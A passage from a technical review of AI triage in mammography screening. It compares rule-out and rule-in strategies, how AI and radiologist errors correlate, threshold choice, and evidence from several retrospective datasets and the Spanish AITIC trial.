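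They credit C. Shen with noting the effects for rule-out in a 2008 paper on believe-the-positive and believe-the-negative tests, and they add a proof for the joint curves with a fixed AI threshold and a wide class of copulas. The proof covers the four copulas above and any other family in which C rises steadily with the parameter that controls correlation. It compares stronger with weaker agreement only within one family. Across families, the pair of readers with the higher correlation doesn't always perform better, as the Clayton and Gaussian figures show.

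With both thresholds fixed, stronger agreement among women with cancer raises sensitivity under the rule-out rule. The false-positive fraction does not change, because it depends only on women without cancer, so the point on the rule-out curve moves straight up. Stronger agreement among women without cancer raises the false-positive fraction, which moves the point to the right and is worse. The rule-in formula subtracts C, so stronger agreement moves its points down for women with cancer and to the left for women without cancer.

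Rule-out loses a cancer only when the AI misses one that the radiologist would have caught, so it loses none if both miss the same cancers. It prevents a false alarm only when the radiologist would have raised one and the AI does not. If both flag the same harmless cyst, the woman is still recalled.

Rule-in detects an additional cancer only when the AI flags one that the radiologist missed, so an AI that finds the same cancers as the radiologist does not improve detection. For false alarms, more overlap is better, because wrongly flagging a woman whom the radiologist would have recalled anyway does not add a recall.

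The table applies a Gaussian copula to the example of 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. The correlations, 0.5 among women with cancer and 0.2 among women without, are within the range researchers have measured on mammograms.

| Change from the radiologist alone | Independent | Correlations of 0.5 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-out: cancers lost | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Rule-out: false positives avoided | 476 | 359 |
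| Rule-out: false positives avoided per cancer lost | 140 | 178 |
| Rule-in: cancers gained | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Rule-in: false positives added | 274 | 248 |
| Rule-in: false positives added per cancer gained | 38 | 74 |

Agreement between the AI and the radiologist shrinks all four effects, but by different amounts. Compared with independence, rule-out loses 40% fewer cancers and still avoids three quarters as many false positives. It now avoids more than 162 false positives per cancer lost, the exchange rate Fan and colleagues use for American screening, which it did not reach under independence. Rule-in finds less than half as many extra cancers, while its extra false positives fall by less than a tenth. It remains worthwhile at 162, but each extra cancer now comes with twice as many false positives.

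Thompson's repeated test shows how correlation between results affects specificity. If each test has 80% specificity and a person counts as positive when either test is positive, overall specificity is 64% when the results are independent and 68% when their correlation among healthy people is 0.4.

A programme choosing software for rule-out should therefore look for an AI that detects the same cancers as its radiologists but makes different mistakes on healthy women. For rule-in, it should look for an AI that detects cancers its radiologists miss and makes the same mistakes they do on healthy women. The AI's own AUC does not measure this overlap, so one of two products with identical ROC curves could be a good choice for a given job and the other a poor one.

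### Agreement measured on mammograms

Mastrianni and colleagues tested the theory on three sets of mammograms with both AI scores and radiologists' assessments. They measured the correlation between the two separately for images or exams with and without cancer. The correlations below are Pearson's, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| | EMBED (Atlanta) | CSAW-CC (Stockholm) | Radboud (Netherlands) |
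|---|---|---|---|
| With cancer | 119 images | 873 women | 75 women |
| Without cancer | 271 images | 7,850 women | 75 women |
| Radiologist's assessment | Standard categories | Recall or no recall | Rating from 0 to 100 |
| AI's AUC | 0.789 | 0.91 | Higher than the radiologist's |
| Radiologist's AUC (fitted) | 0.847 | 0.85 | 0.921 |
| Correlation, cancer | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Correlation, no cancer | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

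In all three, the AI and the radiologist agreed more about cancers than about healthy women, which favours rule-out. This is probably because some cancers are easier for every reader to see, while false alarms often come from a small feature that only one reader flags.

### When the AI is weaker than the radiologist

EMBED comes from Emory University in Atlanta and covers exams from 2013 to 2020. The researchers took each patient's earliest screening exam and counted an image as cancerous if a biopsy within 180 days confirmed it. They left out women with no exam in the following 500 days, and then discarded cancer-free images at random until cancers made up about 30% of the set. The AI was the runner-up in a 2023 competition and is publicly available.

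The study simulated rule-out at three thresholds, keeping the radiologists' decisions fixed. Its percentages correspond to whole numbers of images, so the results can be compared with the predictions of Obuchowski and Bullen's independence formulas. The radiologists alone flagged 91 of the 119 cancerous images and 63 of the 271 others.

| AI sensitivity and specificity | Cancers still flagged, if independent | Cancers still flagged, measured | False positives left, if independent | False positives left, measured |
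|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.3% and 70% | 66 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| 85% and 50% | 77 | 83 | 32 | 32 |
| 98% and 10% | 89 | 91 | 57 | 59 |

The independence assumption predicted the false positives almost exactly, as a correlation of 0.09 would suggest, but greatly overestimated how many cancers rule-out would lose. At the strictest threshold, it predicted a loss of 25 of the 91 cancers, and the measured loss was 17. At the middle threshold, it predicted 14 and the measured loss was 8. The copula models came closer, and the measured results fell within the range of the three that were plotted.

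At the most lenient threshold, AI rule-out lost none of the cancers the radiologists had detected. The paper reports a sensitivity of 76.3% for the radiologists alone and 76.5% with rule-out, but rule-out can't add detections. The two were probably equal, because 76.5% corresponds to 91 of 119 images and 76.3% corresponds to no whole number out of 119.

Losing 17 of 91 cancers would be unacceptable in a real programme, and the AI was clearly the weaker reader. But the modelled joint curve at the strictest threshold lay above the radiologists' curve for false-positive fractions up to about 15%. To achieve that gain, the radiologist would have to recall more readily among the exams the AI retains. She would then detect some more cancers, and because the AI removes many of her false alarms, the overall false-positive fraction would stay the same.

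For that comparison, the researchers had only one operating point for the radiologists and assumed that the rest of their curve had the same shape as the AI's. The sample is also unusual, because the radiologists' specificity was 77%, far below the 92% in national figures. This may be partly because the researchers required a later exam, which women recalled by the radiologist are more likely to have on record.

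### When the AI is stronger

CSAW-CC contains screening exams from the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Women counted as healthy had no cancer diagnosis throughout the seven-year screening period, and an exam counted as cancer-positive if one of its images showed a cancer found within two years. Two radiologists had read each exam, but the researchers used only one radiologist's decisions, to imitate American single reading. Those decisions had a sensitivity of 66% and a false-positive fraction of 11%. The AI was a commercial product that its maker had trained on other data.

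Rule-out performed better than the radiologist alone at all three modelled AI thresholds. With the AI's false-positive fraction set at 20%, the joint curve was also better than the AI alone over most of its length. At the more cautious settings of 60% and 80%, it was generally worse than the AI alone. The radiologist judges the exams the AI retains, so if the AI retains most exams and the radiologist is less accurate than the AI, the combined result moves towards the radiologist's.

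The positive and negative predictive values both rose under rule-out at every threshold tested. This is one of the exceptions to Marshall's pattern, because the two correlations, 0.67 and 0.07, were so far apart. In EMBED, where the correlations were closer and the AI was weaker, the two predictive values rose together only at the most lenient threshold.

The researchers also divided the exams by breast density, which software estimated as a percentage. Dense tissue can hide tumours because both look white on a mammogram. The table shows rule-out results with the AI threshold set so that half of all exams without cancer score negative.

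| Breast density | Share of patients | AI's AUC | Radiologist's AUC | Correlation, cancer | Sensitivity, without and with rule-out | Specificity, without and with rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7.5% | 10.5% | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.597 | 81.8%, 81.8% | 88.3%, 95.4% |
| 7.5–22% | 40.5% | 0.928 | 0.881 | 0.670 | 71.8%, 71.6% | 89.0%, 94.3% |
| 22–46% | 40% | 0.895 | 0.828 | 0.671 | 61.2%, 61.0% | 89.3%, 93.7% |
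| 46–100% | 9% | 0.859 | 0.783 | 0.640 | 51.9%, 51.9% | 89.3%, 93.6% |

Rule-out lost one cancer in each of the two middle groups and none in the others, so measured sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the AI's misses were independent of the radiologist's, it would have fallen by about two points. An AUC of 0.91 implies that the AI missed about 3% of cancers at this threshold, assuming its scores for cancers and non-cancers follow bell curves of equal width. A radiologist with 66% sensitivity would have caught about two-thirds of those.

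Rule-out helped less in denser breasts, removing about 61% of the radiologist's false alarms in the least dense group and about 40% in the densest. Using a single threshold for everyone probably explains part of this difference, since the AI separates healthy women from women with cancer less well in dense tissue. The table also shows that the radiologist missed nearly half of the cancers in the densest breasts, with or without the AI. Rule-out cannot fix this, because only a rule that adds recalls could find those cancers.

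Counting cancers found within two years of the exam includes some that were not yet visible at the exam. When the AI and the radiologist both miss such a cancer, it counts as agreement, so the correlation among cancers is higher than it would be with a shorter follow-up. The agreement is still real for rule-out, because ruling out an exam cannot lose a cancer that the radiologist would have missed anyway.

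The other feature, that the radiologist gave only a yes or a no, has the opposite effect. Even if her underlying suspicion matched the AI's scores perfectly and followed a bell curve, the measured correlation would be only about 0.77 among the cancers and 0.60 among the other exams. Mastrianni and colleagues describe their correlations for this dataset and for EMBED as rough, and the true ones may well be higher in both groups.

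### Testing rule-in

Of the three datasets, the researchers tested rule-in only on the Radboud data. Twelve Dutch screening radiologists each read the same 150 mammograms, taken between 2016 and 2019, and rated the likelihood of cancer on a slider from 0 to 100. These fine ratings let the researchers plot a radiologist's ROC curve from data instead of assuming most of it. They used the radiologist with the sixth-highest AUC to represent an average reader. The AI was Transpara, a commercial product, and each exam's score was the highest among four regions of the mammogram.

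The rule-out threshold was set at an AI false-positive fraction of 45% and the rule-in threshold at 5%. Rule-out, rule-in and the two together each performed better than the radiologist alone but worse than the AI alone. The AI performed much better than the radiologist here, and it would have classified the exams it left to her better than she did.

In all three cases, the curve calculated from the readings was close to the copula models, while the curve that assumed independence was not. The theorems imply that, for rule-in, ignoring the correlation of 0.45 among the cancers overstates how many extra cancers the AI finds, and ignoring the correlation of 0.29 among the healthy women overstates the extra false alarms. The 0.29 was the highest correlation among healthy women in the three datasets, so shared false alarms helped rule-in more here than they would have in Atlanta or Stockholm.

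The evidence for rule-in is nonetheless limited. A false-positive fraction of 5% among 75 healthy women is about four women, so one more or fewer would change it by 1.3 percentage points. Half of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in screening, and the radiologists were reading for an experiment, so no patient's care depended on their answers. How common cancer is does not directly affect sensitivity and specificity, but a radiologist who sees cancer in every second exam may well judge a doubtful shadow differently from one who sees a few cancers a month.

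## Both rules worked through on one group of patients

The test sets in the previous section had a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees, and only the smallest tested both rules. A larger table of counts from San Francisco allows a comparison at the real prevalence. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) scored 114,229 screening mammograms from 2006 to 2023, all of which radiologists had read as usual. They used the one-year score from Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. For 864 of the mammograms (0.76%), biopsy or surgery confirmed breast cancer within 12 months.

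### The counts

For each threshold from 0.01 to 0.85, the table splits the exams by three yes-or-no facts: whether the score is above the threshold, whether the radiologist recalled the woman, and whether she had cancer. That makes eight cells. These are the counts at three thresholds:

| | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score at or below the threshold** | 41,127 | 85,220 | 107,506 |
| Not recalled, no cancer | 38,634 | 79,194 | 98,903 |
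| Not recalled, cancer | 19 | 82 | 131 |
| Recalled, no cancer | 2,444 | 5,803 | 8,128 |
| Recalled, cancer | 30 | 141 | 344 |
| **Score above the threshold** | 73,102 | 29,009 | 6,723 |
| Not recalled, no cancer | 65,555 | 24,995 | 5,286 |
| Not recalled, cancer | 129 | 66 | 17 |
| Recalled, no cancer | 6,732 | 3,373 | 1,048 |
| Recalled, cancer | 686 | 575 | 372 |

No exam scored 0.01 or lower, so the row for 0.01 shows the radiologists working alone. They recalled 716 of the 864 women with cancer and 9,176 of the 113,365 without, for a sensitivity of 82.9% and a specificity of 91.9%.

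Mirai's scores are not probabilities of cancer: of the 6,723 exams that scored above 0.50, only 389 (5.8%) had cancer.

### Each rule on the same women

Rule-out at 0.05 leaves 73,102 exams for radiologists to read. The programme recalls the women in the last two rows of the first column, 686 with cancer and 6,732 without. Rule-in at 0.50 keeps all the radiologists' recalls and adds the women flagged only by the AI, 17 with cancer and 5,286 without. With both thresholds, exams scoring 0.05 or less count as negative, women whose exams score above 0.50 are recalled directly, and radiologists read the rest.

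Bernstein and colleagues studied only rule-out, and they reported error rates among the removed exams rather than the sensitivity and specificity of the whole process. The rule-in and combined figures below are new calculations from their counts.

| | Cancers found | Sensitivity | False positives | Specificity | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 716 | 82.9% | 9,176 | 91.9% | 114,229 |
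| Rule-out at 0.05 | 686 | 79.4% | 6,732 | 94.1% | 73,102 (−36%) |
| Rule-out at 0.20 | 575 | 66.6% | 3,373 | 97.0% | 29,009 (−75%) |
| Rule-in at 0.50, direct recall | 733 | 84.8% | 14,462 | 87.2% | 107,506 (−5.9%) |
| Rule-in at 0.50, second look | 716 to 733 | 82.9% to 84.8% | 9,176 to 14,462 | 87.2% to 91.9% | 119,532 (+4.6%) |
| Both thresholds, direct recall | 703 | 81.4% | 12,018 | 89.4% | 66,379 (−42%) |

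Rule-out at 0.05 avoids 81 false positives for each cancer it loses, and at 0.20 it avoids 41. Both are well below the 162 that Fan and colleagues use as the American exchange rate, so on accuracy alone neither threshold beats the radiologists. The only threshold in the table that does is 0.02, which removes 10% of exams, loses 2 cancers and avoids 593 false positives.

The case for a higher threshold therefore rests on reading time. At 0.05, the programme saves about 1,370 readings for each cancer it misses. This trade-off is similar to giving up double reading, since the Dutch second reader described earlier needed roughly 1,200 readings to find each extra cancer. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 is much less favourable, because it removes another 44,093 exams and misses another 111 cancers, which saves only about 400 readings per missed cancer.

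Rule-in does worse here than in the invented example. Direct recall at 0.50 adds 311 false positives for each extra cancer, compared with 38 in the example when independence is assumed. The ratio falls to 161 only when the threshold reaches 0.70. At that threshold, the AI adds 5 cancers to the 716 the radiologists found, and 805 false positives to their 9,176.

A second look could improve that ratio, but the result depends on the radiologists. They would reread 5,303 exams, including 17 from women with cancer. If they recognised all 17 cancers, that would be 312 rereadings per cancer found, which is good by Dutch standards. If they recognised 4, it would be about 1,300. Their false positives matter just as much. Recalling one in ten of the healthy women would add 529 false positives, or 31 per cancer found if they recognised all 17 and 132 if they recognised 4.

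The combined rule reduces readings by 42%, but its sensitivity and specificity are lower than those of the radiologists alone. The low threshold misses 30 cancers that the radiologists would have detected and avoids 2,444 false positives. The high threshold detects 17 additional cancers but adds 5,286 false positives.

This is not true of every pair of thresholds. With 0.02 and 0.80, the programme would find 717 cancers, produce 8,747 false positives and save 10% of readings, which is better than the radiologists on all three measures. But it would find only one more cancer than they did, and a pair chosen as the best after seeing the outcomes will probably do a little worse on new patients.

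### What independence would have predicted

At a threshold of 0.20, Mirai alone has a sensitivity of 74.2% and a specificity of 75.0%. For rule-out, multiplying its sensitivity by the radiologists' gives 61.5%, while the measured sensitivity is 66.6%. The formula for specificity gives 98.0%, while the measured specificity is 97.0%.

| | If independent | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-out at 0.20: cancers lost | 185 | 141 |
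| Rule-out at 0.20: false positives avoided | 6,880 | 5,803 |
| Rule-in at 0.50: cancers gained | 67 | 17 |
| Rule-in at 0.50: false positives added | 5,821 | 5,286 |

Mirai and the radiologists missed many of the same cancers. At a threshold of 0.20, they both missed the same 82 cancers, compared with 38 expected if their misses were independent. The phi coefficient between their results is 0.31 among women with cancer and 0.08 among women without. Mastrianni and colleagues found the same pattern in Atlanta and Stockholm.

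Because of the overlap, rule-out loses 44 fewer cancers, but it also avoids fewer false alarms, so the number of false alarms avoided per cancer lost rises only from 37 to 41. The overlap greatly reduces the number of extra cancers that rule-in finds. Mirai flags 45% of all cancers at 0.50, and under independence it would flag the same share of the 148 cancers the radiologists missed, but it flags only 17 of them (11%). A planner who knew only the AI's own accuracy would have expected about four times as many extra cancers as it found.

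### Gross, net and adjusted false omission rates

Bernstein and colleagues measure the harm of rule-out with three versions of the false omission rate, the share of removed exams that have cancer.

- The gross rate counts every cancer among the removed exams. At 0.05 it is 49 of 41,127, or 0.12%. It equals one minus the AI's negative predictive value.
- The net rate leaves out cancers that the radiologists would have missed anyway. At 0.05 they missed 19 of the 49, so the net rate is 30 of 41,127, or 0.07%.
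- The adjusted net rate also gives credit for cancers that the radiologists used to miss and would now find, because they read fewer exams and more of those exams have cancer.

The key printed with their table of thresholds assigns the wrong numerators to these rates; their worked examples have the right ones.

At 0.20, the gross rate is 0.26% and the net rate is 0.17%, but the net rate corresponds to 141 cancers, a fifth of all those the radiologists found.

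The net rate is the right measure of the loss from rule-out if radiologists go on reading as before. The adjusted rate depends on an assumption about how their reading would change. Bernstein and colleagues assumed that radiologists would newly detect 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the missed cancers among the retained exams. They used 30% for their main results and called it illustrative, since nobody knows the true figure.

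Their main finding, that a 36% smaller caseload leads to no additional missed cancers, depends on that 30%. At the 0.05 threshold, the retained exams include 129 cancers that the radiologists missed. Finding 30% of these would add 39 cancers, more than the 30 lost. Radiologists would need to find about 23% of them to make up for the loss. If they found 10%, the programme would miss 17 more cancers than before, and if they found none, it would miss 30 more. The count of 30 lost cancers is also small, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 20 to 43.

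At 0.20, the programme would miss more cancers than before under any assumption. The retained exams include only 66 cancers that the radiologists originally missed, and even if they found all of them, the programme would still miss 75 more cancers than before.

The adjusted rate also leaves out false alarms. Radiologists who recall more readily will recall more healthy women, a risk that Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge but do not count. Even if the net figure were zero, some patients would lose and others would gain, because the 30 women whose cancers go unread are not the women whose cancers the radiologists newly find.

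The paper focuses less on false positives because the false discovery rate stays between about 98% and 99% at all the thresholds it considers. That rate is the share of retained exams without cancer, but the radiologist reads most of those exams as normal. The number of healthy women recalled is a better measure, and it falls from 9,176 to 6,732 at a threshold of 0.05 and to 3,373 at 0.20.

### Choosing the threshold

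Bernstein and colleagues show two ways to choose a threshold but recommend neither result. The first is to maximise the Youden index for the AI alone, which gives a threshold of 0.20. The index changes little around that point. It is 0.488 at both 0.19 and 0.23, but rule-out loses 135 cancers at 0.19 and 161 at 0.23.

The authors object to Fan and colleagues' method because it needs a weighting of missed cancers against false positives that is hard to define or justify. But the Youden index also contains such a weighting, which depends on the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.76%, one missed cancer counts as much as 131 false positives. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, argues that how serious a decision maker considers a missed cancer is unlikely to change with the prevalence, and advises against using the index by default.

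Rule-out adds a further problem because the index, when applied to the AI alone, counts a healthy woman's exam as an error if the AI retains it, although usually the only consequence is that somebody reads it. Near the best threshold, removing 131 more healthy exams therefore offsets removing one more exam with cancer. At 0.20, about 7% of the removed healthy exams would have led to a recall, so removing those 131 saves 131 readings and avoids about 9 false alarms.

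The index leads to a different conclusion when it is calculated for the whole process instead. It is 0.748 for the radiologists alone, 0.636 for rule-out at 0.20 and 0.735 for rule-out at 0.05. Of the thresholds in the table, again only 0.02 improves on the radiologists, with an index of 0.751.

The second method sets the threshold where the adjusted net rate reaches zero. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a regulator could adopt it, after a reader study to estimate how many extra cancers radiologists find among retained exams. The permitted saving varies widely with that estimate:

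| Missed cancers among retained exams that radiologists would now find | Highest threshold with no net loss | Exams removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None in the table | – |
| 10% | 0.03 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 53% |

A third method, used in *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), needs no assumption about radiologists. It checks a threshold by calculating an upper confidence limit on the share of removed exams with cancer, using the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) formula at 99% confidence. Unlike the gross rate, this limit accounts for sample size. On 4,797 Canadian exams, the paper's model removed 19.7%, with an upper limit of 0.70%. For Mirai at 0.05, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.17%.

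The limit is hard to interpret without the local prevalence. The Canadian exams had a prevalence of 2.5%, so 0.70% was a real reduction. In San Francisco, removing 41,127 exams at random would give a limit below 0.9%. The limit also applies only to the gross rate, which includes cancers that the radiologists would have missed.

Shafie and colleagues also used the threshold in training their model, recalculating it repeatedly and penalising the model for any cancer that scored below it or only slightly above. On 9,530 US and Australian exams, at a target sensitivity of 98%, the share removed was 14.3%, compared with 9.9% for the best of the other training methods. The model's AUC was slightly lower than with the other methods, so AUC would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for rule-out.

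### How far the figures carry over

Mirai is designed to predict risk rather than detect tumours, so a detection system would probably do better under both rules. Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, ran four models on the same Stockholm exams. When they set each model to match the 70.7% sensitivity of double reading, Mirai had a specificity of 87.8% and flagged 2,374 healthy exams, while Transpara, the best detection system, had a specificity of 97.1% and flagged 567.

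The gap also appears in the low scores used for rule-out. In Norway, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found 1.8% of screen-detected cancers among the 70% of exams with the lowest scores. In San Francisco, the lowest 70% by Mirai score held 17% of the cancers the radiologists had found. Differences in population and reading practice can hardly explain a nearly tenfold gap. Mirai was also at a disadvantage because it used only two-dimensional images, while the radiologists had tomosynthesis for some of the women.

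The 12-month follow-up overstates the radiologists' sensitivity. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, the measured sensitivity of double reading fell from 93% with 12 months of follow-up to 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48. Longer follow-up would hardly change the number of cancers lost to rule-out, because the radiologists had recalled those women at screening.

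Rule-in would probably look better with longer follow-up, because some of the 5,286 women who count as its false positives may have had a cancer that was diagnosed in the second or third year. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system flagged 25.1% of exams that preceded a cancer found at the next screening three years later, though it marked the precise lesion in only 53.1% of those.

All the exams come from one institution, and even there the scores shifted. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) used the same 114,229 exams to set a Mirai threshold that would flag the 10% of women with the highest scores. At a San Francisco public hospital in 2024 and 2025, that threshold flagged 12.7% of 4,145 women. They also cite an earlier study in which a different AI was expected to flag 14% and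 flagged 29%. A shift like that leads to extra recalls under rule-in, and under rule-out it leaves radiologists with more exams to read than planned.

None of these rules was used in any woman's care. Radiologists read every exam without knowing its score, so the results for both rules depend on the assumption that radiologists would read exams the same way if the rules were in use.

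## Rule-out in use: exams that no radiologist reads

The San Francisco calculation is one of many simulations of rule-out on old exams. For years, such simulations were almost the only evidence on rule-out in breast screening. In March 2026, results came out from AITIC, a Spanish trial with two reading strategies. Under one of them, radiologists read only the exams that the AI did not rule out.

### From the image to the result

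Rule-out takes five steps:

1. The software checks whether it can process the exam.
2. The AI scores the exam.
3. The software compares the score with the threshold.
4. If the score is low, the system issues a normal result and no radiologist opens the images.
5. Radiologists read everything else, including exams that the software could not score.

The system in AITIC sorted exams into ten risk categories and cleared categories 1 to 7. Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2022), in *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography*, instead set their threshold at the score where the AI would catch 99% of cancers in a set of exams kept for tuning, then applied it to new exams.

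AI software cannot score every exam. The software in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* could handle only exams with exactly four images, and some women need more, for example because their breasts are large. Radiologists have to read those exams, so a study that leaves them out overstates the reduction in workload. Pedemonte and colleagues left out exams whose outcome they could not establish, such as those of women with no biopsy and no later exam, but in a clinic the software would have to score those too.

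Poor images are another danger. A radiologist who sees a blurred or badly positioned mammogram can ask for a new one, but nobody will if the AI has cleared the exam. A tumour outside the picture cannot raise the score. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the AITIC investigators call automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the AI "necessary steps" before a programme leaves exams unread.

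The threshold can also behave differently from one clinic to the next. Pedemonte and colleagues applied a single threshold to exams from three sources and two models of mammography machine, and the share of exams it removed varied fivefold:

| Source of exams | Hologic Selenia | Hologic Selenia Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| University hospital, St. Louis | 54.0% | 34.9% |
| Chain of US screening clinics | 36.5% | 10.0% |
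| UK screening programme | 37.2% | 13.8% |

Missing previous mammograms may explain part of the gap between the two American sources. The algorithm used a woman's previous mammogram when one was available, which was the case for 71.2% of exams at the St. Louis hospital and 4.1% at the clinics. At the clinics, the algorithm removed fewer exams than planned and missed none of the 330 cancers.

### Seven years of simulations

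Pedemonte and colleagues list two early simulations from 2019 that removed 17.0% and 19.3% of exams at a sensitivity of 99%, and one from 2020 that removed 34.1%. Their own algorithm removed 41.6% of 11,592 exams in St. Louis and would have prevented 31.1% of the false alarms. It removed none of the cancers radiologists had found, but the sample had only 101 cancers, so the true loss could be as high as 4%. A less cautious threshold removed 56.4% of exams and missed two cancers.

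Later simulations removed more than half of the exams, usually with some form of rule-in. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes one in which the AI cleared normal exams and recalled the most suspicious ones by itself. Readings fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, with no meaningful loss of sensitivity. In a German study that AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports, the AI cleared 63% of exams and assisted the radiologists with the rest, and sensitivity rose from 87.2% to 89.8%. Rule-out cannot have caused this increase, so the assistance must have.

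The most recent Norwegian simulation, by Moshina and colleagues (2026), covers 30,724 tomosynthesis exams from the national programme. Yao and Chae (2026) report in their commentary, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, that the AI's AUC was 0.93 for screen-detected and interval cancers combined. Giving the AI a woman's earlier exams made no significant difference. If radiologists had read only the exams the AI scored as high risk, they would have done about 70% fewer readings and missed 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers. In a programme that finds 60 cancers per 10,000 women screened, that is between one and two missed cancers per 10,000 women.

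Two other studies from the same Norwegian national programme show how much such a figure depends on the software. All three studies removed 70% of exams. When Larsen and colleagues ran an older system over 122,969 exams, the detection rate fell from 61 to 53 cancers per 10,000 women, a loss of 13%. The system in the study of a million exams would have lost 1.8%.

### Weighing lost cancers against false alarms

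All these studies of pure rule-out kept the radiologists' original decisions, so sensitivity could not rise and specificity could not fall, however good the AI was. Fan and colleagues therefore need a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity to tell whether an AI is useful.

One option is to compare predictive values. The positive predictive value rises whenever the AI is better than guessing. In Larsen and colleagues' data, it rose from 19% to 44% at the setting that lost 13% of the cancers. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the negative predictive value rises. If both rise, the combined process is on a higher ROC curve than the radiologist alone, provided that both curves have the usual smooth shape. But researchers can calculate the negative predictive value only if they know which women with negative results had cancer, and that takes long follow-up.

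Fan and colleagues prefer expected utility, which gives each of the four possible outcomes a value and averages over all the women screened:

U = U_TP × P(TP) + U_FP × P(FP) + U_TN × P(TN) + U_FN × P(FN)

P is the share of women with each outcome, and the letters stand for true and false positives and negatives. For a comparison of two workflows, only one ratio matters, the relative utility:

U_rel = (U_TP − U_FN) ÷ (U_TN − U_FP)

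U_rel is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed cancer, which Fan and colleagues put at 162 for the United States. Because every recalled woman has further tests, a programme can compare workflows using two rates it already records. For each workflow, it divides the recall rate by 1 + U_rel and subtracts the result from the detection rate. The workflow with the higher value is better.

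Yala and colleagues simulated rule-out on 26,540 US mammograms, 0.7% of them with cancer, each read by one radiologist. Rule-out removed 19.3% of the exams from the radiologists' workload, lowered sensitivity from 90.6% to 90.1% and raised specificity from 93.5% to 94.2%. That is about one more missed cancer and about 184 fewer false alarms. If one missed cancer counts as much as 162 false alarms, the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 22 false alarms. Missing one more cancer would have turned this into a net loss equivalent to 140 false alarms. Fan and colleagues found no significant improvement at any threshold in this study, whether they used predictive values or expected utility.

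The method's weakness is its estimate of 162. The 14% margin of error extends to 185, which would eliminate the gain in this example. The estimate also treats American radiologists' present recall decisions as ideal, so if they recall too many women, it is too high and biases the method against rule-out. For Larsen and colleagues' European data, Fan and colleagues had to estimate another value from earlier research, and again found no significant improvement.

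The formula also treats all missed cancers alike. Patients might accept a cancer missed by a radiologist more readily than one missed because nobody read the exam, and doctors might consider missing a slow-growing tumour less serious than missing an aggressive one. A programme could assign separate values to these cases, but it would have even less evidence for those values.

### The AITIC trial

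The Córdoba team behind AITIC had already simulated this approach by running an earlier version of the same software, Transpara, on 15,987 old exams, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes. In the trial's registration, which appears in Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Cordoba*, the team predicted that reading only the exams scored above 7 would cut workload by more than half without harming detection or recall.

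The trial took place in the city's public screening programme between March 2022 and January 2024. The analysis included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71, of whom 17,333 had two-dimensional mammography and 13,968 had tomosynthesis. Each exam went through both strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the exam without AI. In the AI strategy, the software cleared 19,917 low-risk exams, and two radiologists read each of the other 11,384 with AI support. This paired design removes chance differences between groups of women. No woman depended on the AI alone, because radiologists read every exam under the standard strategy.

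OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives these results:

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False-positive rate | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The number of readings fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), according to the abstract reproduced in Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Recalls rose by 14.8% (interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The whole interval is above the 5% rise that the investigators had agreed in advance to tolerate, so the AI strategy failed on recall. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast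 cancers, reduces workload* wrongly reports the opposite.

The positive predictive values imply about 222 extra recalls, of which 30 found a cancer and 192 were false alarms. That is 6.4 false alarms per extra cancer, almost the same as the 6.5 for the second reader in the Dutch study described earlier. The Dutch programme needed a second reading of every exam, while the AI strategy used 39,834 fewer readings than standard practice.

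The time saved was probably less than 63.6%, because the exams left for radiologists are the harder ones. Radiologists recalled about 15% of the women whose exams they read under the AI strategy. The count of readings also excludes the discussions that follow when two readers disagree.

The results differed by type of imaging:

| Change under the AI strategy | Two-dimensional mammography | Tomosynthesis |
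|---|---|---|
| Readings | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | +1.6 | Stable |
| Recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | Stable |

Multiplying the two-dimensional figures by the 17,333 women gives about 28 extra cancers and 225 extra recalls. Two-dimensional mammography therefore accounts for nearly all the extra detections and all the extra recalls. With tomosynthesis, the AI strategy cut readings by about two thirds and otherwise changed little.

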